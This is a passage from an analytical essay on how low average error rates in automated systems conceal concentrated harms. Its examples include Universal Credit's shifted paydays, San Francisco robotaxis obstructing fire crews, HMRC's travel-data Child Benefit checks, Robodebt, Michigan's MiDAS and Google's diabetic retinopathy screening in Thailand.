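There is less evidence about what the designers believed. At a workshop in January 2012, officials estimated that weekends and bank holidays would affect 30 million benefit payments a year. They recommended paying claimants early in those cases, "much like in work". Yet Rose found no document in which officials warned the minister that early wages would upset the calculation. Also that January, the minister wanted to let people paid monthly choose an assessment period that suited their payday, but the department dropped the idea after further work.

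One departmental witness said that wages due at the end of the month could not move between periods as long as employers reported the contractual payday instead of the actual one. HMRC's guidance told employers to do this, but the claimants' employers evidently did not. The guidance also might not have helped people whose contracts set payday as the last working day. The department's estimate of the problem therefore depended on which date thousands of payroll offices reported.

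### The argument from automation and cost

Johnson first asked the department to recalculate her award. The regulations let officials disregard wrong or late data, but an official refused because the employer's information was "accurate and timely".

The women could not avoid the problem themselves. Johnson's employer paid all its staff on the same date. Claire Woods, another claimant, closed her claim and opened a new one, but the department gave her the same assessment period because she had reclaimed within six months.

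In court, the government argued that the system depended on automation. It said a computer could calculate millions of awards a month only if the inputs were simple and clear, as actual pay received within fixed dates was. Automation, it argued, saved administrative money that could go to claimants and adjusted awards quickly when a claimant's circumstances changed. The government also argued that any system with clear rules would produce some hard cases.

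The government also said a solution would be expensive. The department had spent £1.3 billion on the computer system by September 2018 and expected to spend another £1 billion. One official testified that a change would require a complete rebuild costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another put the minimum cost at £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. Correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half and carry a higher risk of error. One correction for each of 85,000 people would take about 127,500 hours.

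If all 85,000 had lost as much as Johnson did in 2018, they would have lost about £41 million a year in total. The actual figure could be quite different, because claimants without a work allowance had none to lose and some others had a larger allowance than Johnson.

### Why the Court of Appeal found the inaction irrational

The women won twice, for different reasons. The High Court held that the department had misread its own regulations. Earnings had to be "based on" the amounts received in a period, and the judges thought this wording allowed a wage to be assigned to the month it belonged to.

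The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in June 2020, partly because of the argument about automation. If officials had to decide which period each payment related to, they would face the same question about every bonus, commission and lump sum. But the court held that the minister had acted irrationally by not making an exception for shifted paydays. In English law, this means her decision was outside the range of reasonable decisions open to her, which is very hard to prove.

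Rose compared the harm of leaving the problem alone with the difficulty of fixing it. To assess the harm, she considered how many people were affected and for how long, how arbitrary the effect was, and how it conflicted with the purpose of the benefit. Tens of thousands of people had the problem for as long as they stayed on Universal Credit in a job with that payday. Woods's sister, whose assessment periods began on the 15th, did not have it. Universal Credit was supposed to encourage work, but Woods had been reluctant to take a promotion because two payments of the higher wage in one assessment period would have wiped out her award. She also put off a career in the National Health Service, which pays its staff at the end of the month.

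Rose did not accept that a solution required giving up automation. The program could check whether a claimant's payday coincided with the end of her assessment period. If two roughly equal wage payments then appeared in one period around a weekend or bank holiday, it could move the second to the next period. The department had amended the regulations many times without breaking the program. Officials had also told the minister in 2012 that the system might be able to flag unusual changes in earnings.

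She accepted that clear rules produce hard cases. A minimum age of 18 can be reasonable even though it excludes somebody who is a day too young. But a narrow exception for shifted paydays would leave the general rule intact, so the need for a clear rule did not justify this result. Lord Justice Underhill agreed, but stressed that the decision depended on its particular facts and did not make Universal Credit as a whole unlawful.

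The court's comments on cost are weaker than its account of the harm. Rose inferred from the program's complexity and history of changes that a fix was possible, although officials who ran the program had given evidence to the contrary. Later events largely supported her inference.

### The amendment and the paydays it leaves out

Regulations that came into force on 16 November 2020 allow the department to treat one of two monthly wages in a period as earnings from a different period, according to CPAG's *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay*. At first, staff made the changes by hand. In August 2021 the department updated the program to find cases of two monthly wages in one period automatically.

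The update does not catch every case. Hall, in *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now*, writes that CPAG kept hearing from people whose double wages the system had missed, in some cases repeatedly. She suggests that the system may work less well when the second wage has to move forward than when the first has to move back. Staff still seemed to be making the adjustments manually. Her evidence comes from people who sought help, so it shows that the system misses some cases but not how often.

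The amendment covers only regular monthly pay. Someone paid every four weeks has 13 paydays a year, so one of the 12 assessment periods normally contains two. This worker usually has no period without a payday, so they don't lose a work allowance as Johnson did. But their award still drops sharply once a year, sometimes to nothing. A tribunal has held that this treatment of four-weekly pay is lawful. People paid fortnightly also have some periods with an extra wage.

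The four-weekly pay cycle causes more trouble with the benefit cap, a limit on the total benefits a household can receive. A household is exempt in any monthly period when it earns at least as much as a person working 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, which was £604 a month in 2020. A month averages four and a third weeks, so a person who works exactly those hours earns about £558 in four weeks. In 11 periods out of 12, such a worker appears to earn about £46 too little to be exempt.

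In the *Pantellerisco* case (2021), the Court of Appeal found this lawful. The judges saw a fundamental mismatch between four-weekly pay and monthly assessment, and they worried that correcting it would threaten the basis of the whole system. The Supreme Court refused permission to appeal further in August 2022. Hall points to a narrower remedy that the judges did not consider, which is to set the earnings threshold at a level that someone paid every four weeks would reach.

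### Robotaxis in the Tenderloin

Exposure can also be concentrated in a neighbourhood. In 2023 Cruise and Waymo operated driverless taxis in San Francisco, and firefighters filed reports when the cars got in their way. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, state that 11 of 74 incidents reported by the fire department (15%) took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district in the city centre.

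Koopman and Widen took the number from Cyrus Farivar's *Forbes* article of 30 August 2023. According to Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*, Farivar had also obtained an internal memo in which the fire department blamed two stalled Cruise cars in connection with a patient's death. Firefighters described the incidents in written reports, and Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, published the 55 that existed by 8 August. The department filed them as "Unusual Occurrence" reports until June, when it renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports.

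A fire scene may be rare on a driverless car's average trip, but fire crews return to the same places, which could make these scenes routine for the people there. Koopman and Widen describe San Francisco's Tenderloin as one of the busiest places for emergency response in the United States. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a presentation by city officials (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), lists one San Francisco fire engine with about 9,100 calls a year, or 25 a day. Driverless cars can also encounter fire crews repeatedly outside a fire station. Mission Local describes three incidents within a month at one station on Powell Street. A Cruise car drove over fire hoses, and Waymo cars twice blocked an engine from leaving, once for more than eight minutes.

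The figure of 11 in 74 is still weak evidence of a higher risk in the Tenderloin because it doesn't account for how often robotaxis met fire crews there or elsewhere. If 15% of all such meetings happened in the Tenderloin, the cars failed no more often per meeting than in the rest of the city, and the number of meetings alone explains the concentration. If the share was 5%, they failed about three times as often. Residents could face delayed help in either case, but a company could reduce frequent meetings by routing cars away from busy fire stations, whereas a higher failure rate would call for better software.

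The companies did not disclose how often their cars had impeded emergency crews, and Nicholson and colleagues complained about this. The officials believed that the nearly 600 robotaxi incidents of all kinds reported to the city were only a fraction of the total. It is unknown whether firefighters in the Tenderloin were more or less likely than others to write a report. The sample is also small, so even if the 74 reports were a random sample, the underlying share could plausibly be from 9% to 25%.

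One of the 11 incidents was a crash between a Cruise car and a fire truck. Fortune (2023) reported that it injured a passenger, though Cruise believed the injuries were not severe. California withdrew Cruise's permit in October 2023 (The Frisc), so the reports describe an earlier generation of service.

*Exploring the Impact of Built Environment Factors on Robotaxi Crash Frequency*, a student project by Wang, Jiang and Jun, used San Francisco collision reports from 2019 to 2025. It found more robotaxi crashes in denser areas, although the relationship was not linear. This supports the idea that a citywide average hides local differences. But the project counted crashes rather than obstructed fire crews, and denser areas may have more crashes simply because more robotaxis drive there.

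### The wheelchair that moves backwards

Some people face a situation that is rare for others wherever they go. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a policy brief for a disability rights organisation, describes a researcher's test of a driving model using images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her.

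Moura calls this evidence anecdotal. The brief does not name the model, give the number of images, or compare the result with those for other pedestrians or for wheelchair users who move forwards. One failure is not enough to calculate a failure rate or to tell whether the cause was the direction of travel, the wheelchair or something else in the picture.

Jutta Treviranus, an inclusive design researcher whose later work Moura cites, told a similar story earlier. Her 2017 article, *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!*, describes a friend called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and also travels backwards in his wheelchair, faster than most people walk and on a path that can look erratic. Strangers at intersections sometimes grab the chair and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus predicted that machines would understand him no better, but the article reports no test.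 Moura's wheelchair user is a woman, so either the stories describe different people or someone changed the details in retelling.

The stories are more useful for thinking about exposure than about failure rates. Suppose Adam meets five driverless cars a day at crossings, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to recognise him. He can expect 1.8 failures a year. In a city of a million people who each meet as many cars, these failures would add about one per billion encounters to the city's average failure rate. For Adam to expect only one failure in 100 years, the cars' failure rate would have to be about one in 180,000 encounters with him.

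Moura objects to treating disabled people as "edge cases" because developers then give them less attention during design. The brief argues that such failures result from choices about data and goals, not from some people being inherently harder to recognise. Moura also cites analyses of a related problem, which found that standard pedestrian detectors had lower precision for people with darker skin, even without difficult lighting or obstructed views. These analyses are better evidence than the wheelchair test, which did not compare groups.

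More data would probably help, but collecting it carries risks for the people it describes. Moura warns that disabled people already face excessive surveillance and that records of their disabilities can expose them to discrimination.

### Can a low average justify a high risk for a few?

There is a serious case for using the average. A developer with a limited budget will usually prevent more harm by fixing common failures first, and refusing a system that serves one group badly can lead to more deaths overall. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve all road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Suppose a city had 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians. With these cars, it would have 50, 40 of them pedestrians. Banning the cars would prevent 20 pedestrian deaths a year but lead to 70 more deaths among other road users.

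Koopman and Widen nevertheless think that a lower total is not enough. They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, which can include limits on the risk to particular groups as well as on total risk. Those limits are hard to set. A rule that nobody's risk may rise would forbid the imaginary cars even if they killed only one more pedestrian and saved everyone else. A looser rule needs a number for how much extra risk a group may bear, and Koopman and Widen do not give one.

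It matters whether gains and losses reach the same people. In *Johnson*, Rose drew on an earlier case about criminal defence lawyers' fees, which depended partly on the number of pages of evidence. The judges in that case accepted that a crude measure would underpay lawyers for some cases because it would overpay them for others. For a lawyer who takes many cases, the overpayments and underpayments can roughly balance. Johnson had no gains to offset her losses, because every shifted payday either reduced her award over time or left it unchanged, and none gave her an extra allowance.

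Judging a system by its average result is reasonable when the risk falls on different people each time. Before anybody claims, each person faces only a small chance of an unlucky date, and might accept that chance in return for a cheaper system. This argument is much less convincing once the dates are fixed, because the same people then lose money every year and the department has the data to identify them. It is weaker still in Adam's case, because he never had the same chance as everybody else.

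The cost of a remedy also matters. The Court of Appeal required an exception for Johnson, whose problem the department could solve without changing the basic design, but refused one in *Pantellerisco*, where the judges feared it would undermine the design itself. This approach gives developers some incentive to build systems that are expensive to change and then use that expense to argue against exceptions. A low average is a better defence when the developer looked for the people with the highest exposure before finalising the design, while an exception was still cheap.

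## Gaps in official records mistaken for fraud or debt

The welfare department had both of Danielle Johnson's wages in its own data, so officials could see the problem once she pointed it out. A record gap is harder to notice. It occurs when official data systematically miss an event for some people, such as a journey home across a border where nobody checks passports. If an agency treats the missing record as evidence, ordinary conduct looks like a rare offence. In the agency's data, a family that returns from holiday by an unrecorded route looks the same as one that has emigrated and kept claiming benefits.

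### Why most of the flags can be wrong

Suppose a government checks 10,000 families who receive a benefit meant for residents. Fifty of them (0.5%) have emigrated. A search for people who left the country and have no recorded return flags 95% of those fifty. It also flags every resident family whose return went unrecorded.

| | 0.5% of resident families return unrecorded | 5% of resident families return unrecorded |
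|---|---|---|
| Emigrated families flagged | about 48 | about 48 |
| Resident families flagged | about 50 | about 498 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 51% | about 91% |

The search finds 95% of emigrants in both columns. Most flags in the right-hand column are wrong because it has 199 resident families for every family that has left. Even if the search found all fifty emigrants in that column, 91% of its flags would still be wrong.

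In the risk formula, the situation is an unrecorded return, and the exposure is the share of families who make one. The conditional failure rate is close to 100% unless someone does a second check, because the search cannot tell the two kinds of family apart. A second check that cleared a third of the wrongly flagged families would only lower the share of flags that are wrong from 91% to about 87%.

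The two columns could also represent two regions of one country. If 3% of families live in the region with the larger gap, about 57% of flags are wrong nationally, and that average hides that 91% are wrong in that region.

### What the travel data record

HMRC, the United Kingdom's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, broadly to residents who are raising a child. After the first claim, HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates without telling anyone can keep receiving money for years. In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home office, the ministry in charge of the border, about using travel records to find such parents. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, later investigated what happened and published its findings in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

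The scheme compared two sets of records and used no machine learning. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not a program, decided to suspend each payment.

The travel data come mainly from details that airlines and other carriers collect before departure, so they can show a departure even when someone cancels at the last minute or misses the flight. The Home Office does not collect border control data on people leaving the country, and its records of people entering were not on the systems it uses to share data. Until 2026 the comparison covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared never to have returned.

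The gap is larger in Northern Ireland, which has no UK passport checks on its land border with the Republic of Ireland. Many residents use Dublin airport because flights there are cheaper and more frequent. *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025), published by the Belfast news site The Detail, describes two cases. A woman it calls Maria flew from Belfast to Italy and came home through Dublin, so the Home Office had a record of her departure but not her return. Mark Toal, a health service worker, took his family to England by way of Dublin in 2022, and their flight back to Dublin looked like emigration to Ireland, although they were on their way home to Belfast.

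Some gaps in the records were unrelated to Ireland. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that Simon Pilbrow flew out of and back into Heathrow on a five-day trip to Vienna, but HMRC told him it had no record of his return. Another parent had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

### The pilot and its two percentages

The law that allowed the data sharing required HMRC to begin with a pilot. In 2024 HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, meaning claimants whose travel records suggested they had been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant's death, which left 4,183 to investigate.

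Experienced staff then checked the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to report wages and deduct tax, for signs that people were still working. This check cleared 527 people. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, immediately suspended their payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

It found 2,245 of them ineligible. That means HMRC was right to suspend payment in 61% of enquiries, and the travel data were right in 54% of the matches that staff investigated and wrong in the other 46%.

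Even the 2,245 may include some residents, because HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not reply. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that appeals overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. That would explain The Detail's earlier figure of 2,600 stopped payments.

In the pilot, the travel data flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. This means 78% of the flags were wrong. Leaving Northern Ireland out changes the national error rate by only about one percentage point, so nobody would have found the problem by looking at the national figure.

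A rough calculation suggests why the rate was so high. Northern Ireland has just under 3% of the UK's population, so the sample probably included about 5,600 claimants there. The data wrongly flagged about 1.8% of them, compared with 1.0% of residents in the whole sample. It correctly flagged about 0.5%, compared with 1.1% overall. The lower rate of correct flags may be partly due to the same gap in the records, because a family that emigrates through Dublin leaves no record of departure from the UK.

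### "Remote" and "tolerable"

HMRC's data protection assessment recognised that travel data might wrongly suggest that a family had emigrated. According to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, the assessment called this risk "remote" and "tolerable" and the harm "minimal", and relied on appeals to correct mistakes. HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) with the Home Office dates the assessment's last review to 17 June 2025, six months after the pilot ended.

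The choice of denominator may explain how an error rate of 46% came to be called remote. HMRC had separately estimated that the eligible claimants caught by its enquiries would make up less than 1% of everyone who receives Child Benefit, and the pilot roughly supports that estimate. But 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended in the pilot turned out to be eligible.

The situation meets the first three conditions for being environment-generated. The open border and the price of flights are outside the scheme, they persist, and people knew about them. The Home Office had told HMRC not to use travel data in isolation. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds to advise claimants, said it would have warned of the effect on Northern Ireland if consulted.

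The fourth condition is less clear-cut, because HMRC had measured an error rate. An internal document that The Detail obtained forecast that 64% of cases would prove ineligible, so HMRC expected to be wrong about a third of the time. But it had measured that rate using the pilot's procedure, which had changed by the time of the rollout.

### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC began the wider rollout in August 2025. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff had agreed two changes to the process at a workshop in May. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes.

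HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry. It had planned to use staff experienced in checking tax credits, an older benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Deciding from payroll records whether somebody really works in the UK takes judgement, since a payment may be a pension or come from an international employer, so HMRC considered the check too complicated for newcomers to do at the start. By the end of an enquiry, however, the family had already lost its payments and had to prove where it lived. In the pilot, the check had spared 527 of the 1,938 people whom the travel data wrongly flagged. Without it, HMRC would have suspended 37% more eligible claimants in the pilot.

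The workshop also agreed a longer form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). HMRC had learned in the pilot that it needed more information about people who keep their rights to UK benefits under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The form grew from 5 pages and 14 questions to 14 pages and 73 questions, and HMRC sent it untested to these travellers, whatever their nationality. HMRC believes that most claimants in the rollout received this version. The longer form made a false flag harder to remove, though it could not cause one, because claimants had a month to find three months of bank statements, travel bookings, a letter from the child's school and a medical summary.

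Nobody decided on the remaining change, which was that the Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC found out only after the rollout had started. Searching more years covers more trips, which makes it more likely that at least one return went unrecorded. A family with a 1% chance of this each year has a 4.9% chance over five years. The real effect was probably much smaller, because HMRC said that the Home Office matched about the same share of claimants as before, which is also why nobody noticed. But because of the longer period, HMRC questioned some parents about absences from before the child in question was born, and it asked Toal for boarding passes that were three years old.

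### What happened to 23,794 families

HMRC opened 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August and up to about 5,200 a week in October. It had no direct measure of how claimants were being treated. It could track complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, but these did not rise, perhaps because the suspended families made up only about 0.3% of recipients. Telephone calls were a better signal. In mid-September HMRC handled four calls a week for every hundred open enquiries, rising to 19 by early November.

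At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries. It introduced a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by the middle of November, and let other claimants confirm by telephone that they were eligible. The National Audit Office compared the results with the pilot as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
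| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The 38% is not comparable with the pilot's 61%, because HMRC opened enquiries in the pilot only after the payroll check, whereas in the rollout it opened one for all 23,794 matches. Ineligible cases fell from 54% to 38% of all matches, or from 61% to 49% if we leave out everyone whom the payroll check cleared.

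Moving the check therefore explains why thousands more eligible families lost their payments, but it cannot explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both figures include the families that the check cleared. HMRC attributes the fall to the telephone confirmations. The National Audit Office thinks these probably lowered the standard of proof. If so, some of the families that HMRC now counts as eligible may really have left. The longer travel period may also have produced more false flags, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

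Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave more recent totals in a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. By 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of these families as eligible and 9,300 (39%) as ineligible, with about 100 cases open. Earlier reports had made the scheme look worse, partly because HMRC could clear an eligible family more quickly than it could confirm that an ineligible one had left. Only 8% of the cases it had closed by the end of November 2025 were ineligible, compared with 41% by the end of February 2026.

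In Northern Ireland, HMRC opened 826 enquiries and found 744 of the claimants eligible, an error rate of 90%, up from 78% in the pilot. Both rates cover families whom the travel data flagged, before any payroll check, so they are reasonably comparable. The pilot's rate comes from only 129 families, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

About 95% of the wrongly suspended families, however, lived in Great Britain, where HMRC was wrong in about 60% of cases. The Dublin airport problem was the easiest cause to identify and the first to attract attention, but fixing it alone would have left most of the errors in place.

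### HMRC's side

HMRC estimated that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending on Child Benefit, and unreported moves abroad were one of the main causes. Its older methods missed people who left the country without telling any part of HMRC. The obvious alternative, making all 6.9 million families confirm their eligibility from time to time, would have bothered far more people. Most eligible families got their money back fairly soon. HMRC had finished with 76% of them by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, and it backdated the payments. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63 each.

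HMRC put the savings at £15 million for the pilot and £60 million for the first rollout, though it had expected £128 million in the first year. It forecast £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the government's usual minimum of £3. Marks now expects the total to be lower than the original estimate of about £350 million.

These savings are largely estimates of what HMRC would otherwise have kept paying. The £60 million comes to about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. HMRC's forecast for the scheme assumed that an undetected claim would continue for about two and a half years. A family with two children would receive a similar sum over that time, at the current rate of roughly £2,300 a year.

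HMRC did not have to stop payments before asking questions. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for an extra month would have cost between £1 million and £2 million, assuming one or two children each, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, one reason given in an internal document for immediate suspension was that it would prompt people to get in touch. It probably did, but a letter with a deadline would also have prompted them.

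HMRC has since accepted this. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It restored the initial payroll check, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, shortened the forms and excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to the Republic. It opened 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from the second half of April.

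By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. This is not yet better than the first rollout, where the rate was about 51% excluding people cleared by the payroll check. Marks presents the new rate as an improvement on 39%, but that figure includes the people the check cleared, and the new enquiries had already been through it. The new rate could still rise, since ineligible cases took longer to close in 2025. A clearer improvement is that people no longer lose income at the start of a mistaken enquiry.

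Someone who flies from Belfast to Italy and returns through Dublin, as Maria did, can still be flagged. The payroll check should clear Maria because she has a job, but it does not cover people who are self-employed or live on other benefits. In the pilot, it missed more than two-thirds of the families who were still in the UK.

### Robodebt and the missing dates

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the financial year 2010-11. Welfare entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but an annual tax record shows only how much a person earned in a year, not in which weeks. The scheme filled this gap by dividing annual income evenly over the fortnights, a method known as income averaging. Where the average was higher than the income a person had reported while on benefits, the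 scheme treated the difference as evidence of a debt. The calculations were automated but did not use machine learning.

A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for the first half of the financial year, earning $2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings.

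| | Actual record | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, first half | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, second half | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, second half | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due for 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |

She received $6,500, so the calculation gives her a debt of $5,850 that she does not owe. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight. Universal Credit's program had put two months' wages into one period, and averaging causes the reverse error by spreading wages into periods when there were none.

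Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Suppose another woman stays on the benefit all year and earns $1,000 every second fortnight and nothing in between. She is due $50 for each fortnight she works and $500 for each one she doesn't, or $550 every two fortnights. Averaging puts her income at $500 a fortnight, which would entitle her to $300 each time, or $600 in total, because she gets to use the $100 allowance twice. The false debts therefore fall mainly on people who moved between work and benefits during the year.

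Such people were not unusual among those the scheme examined, since losing a job is a common reason to claim. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the official inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings all year. That was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford had warned about the method in 2017 and recalled thinking that the government could not possibly have done it.

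APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that Australia's Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Numerous tribunal decisions also rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that by then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

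A royal commission into Robodebt, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful (Robodebt Royal Commission, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. One of its 57 recommendations was for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions (The Standard, *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*).

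SBS reported that Holmes advised against a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex, and preferred raising welfare payments generally. Victims sought compensation in court instead. The government had already agreed in 2020 to refund the money it had collected and pay A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million after victims reopened the case.

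### Michigan's unanswered questionnaires

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, a rule-based program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It could automatically determine that a claimant had committed fraud. It sometimes spread a person's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so people appeared to have earned money in weeks when they were out of work.

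MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire, often through their online benefits account. Many had found jobs long before and no longer checked the account. If they did not answer within ten days, the program could treat their silence as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The state's unemployment agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (93%). Some of those claimants may still have received too much money through an honest mistake, so the figure measures false accusations rather than false debts. A larger review in 2017 found an error rate of 85% among 40,195 automated findings. The rate was 44% when an employee had taken some part in the decision. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the employees may have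 handled different kinds of cases. They also worked from much the same incomplete records.

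## Clinic conditions that validation left out

Developers of medical AI also have to deal with missing evidence, such as photographs too dark or blurred to read. If they test a system only on readable photographs, its measured accuracy does not apply to patients whose photographs are unreadable. This is filtered validation, which means testing after somebody has removed the difficult cases.

The best-documented example is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. In a screening programme, a nurse or technician photographs the back of each eye, and a trained grader checks the photographs for damage. A photograph is "gradable" if it is clear enough to judge.

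### The photographs that Google set aside

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok. Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested Google's algorithm on 29,943 photographs from the country's national screening programme. The algorithm and one of the programme's regular graders each judged whether a photograph was gradable:

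| | Algorithm: gradable | Algorithm: ungradable |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: gradable | 25,348 | 1,765 |
| Grader: ungradable | 1,239 | 1,591 |

The researchers removed the 4,595 photographs (15%) that either the algorithm or the graders had judged ungradable, then measured accuracy on 25,326 of the rest. The algorithm detected 97% of the cases serious enough to refer to a specialist, compared with 74% for the graders. The algorithm correctly cleared 96% of the other photographs, and the graders cleared 98%.

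The validation used ordinary photographs from Thai clinics and hospitals, taken with several makes of camera, so news reports that contrasted the algorithm's accuracy "in a lab" with real life exaggerated the difference. But the algorithm rejected 3,356 of the photographs, or 11%, and the accuracy figure excludes them. If disease was equally common in the rejected photographs, the algorithm could have detected only about 86% of all cases (97% of 89%).

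When the researchers calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that 20% of photographs would be ungradable. The accuracy figure left out the ungradable photographs.

Other studies also exclude cases. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022), whose full title ends "in real clinical settings", kept 7,195 of 7,454 photographs. *Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), which used a handheld camera, analysed 5,752 of 6,404 patients after dropping unlabelled and ungradable photographs. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review of research in low- and middle-income countries that found nearly 31 studies with the same kind of exclusion.

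There is a reasonable argument for excluding photographs that specialists cannot read, since specialists then cannot say whether the algorithm read them correctly. Researchers can still report rejected photographs as a separate result, as Raumviboonsuk and colleagues did in their supplement, but readers who see only the headline accuracy will miss it.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Google then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to study how they used the system (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. That is nearly double the 11% it had rejected in the earlier validation.

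Lighting and workload both contributed to rejected photographs. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that lighting varied between clinics and that some photographs had blurs or dark areas. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, and rejections added to their workload because they retook or edited photographs to get a result. *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) notes that these nurses were already overburdened and that some clinics lacked rooms suitable for taking good photographs.

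The software ran on remote servers, so the clinic had to upload each photograph over its internet connection. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With one photograph of each eye, uploading alone would take two to three minutes per patient, which limits a clinic that uploads one photograph at a time to 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse described a morning when patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic screened only ten in the first two hours.

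At first, the study's rules required every patient with a rejected photograph to see an ophthalmologist on another day. Most Thais with diabetes live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work, so the visit could mean a long journey and lost wages. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye.

Automatic referral would also have overwhelmed the specialists. Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If the system rejected photographs from 20% of them, automatic referral would add 540,000 specialist visits a year, or 360 for every ophthalmologist in the country, to the visits from patients with visible disease. Beede's team changed the rules during the study so that a specialist first reviewed the rejected photograph and the patient's medical records, and referred the patient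 only if necessary.

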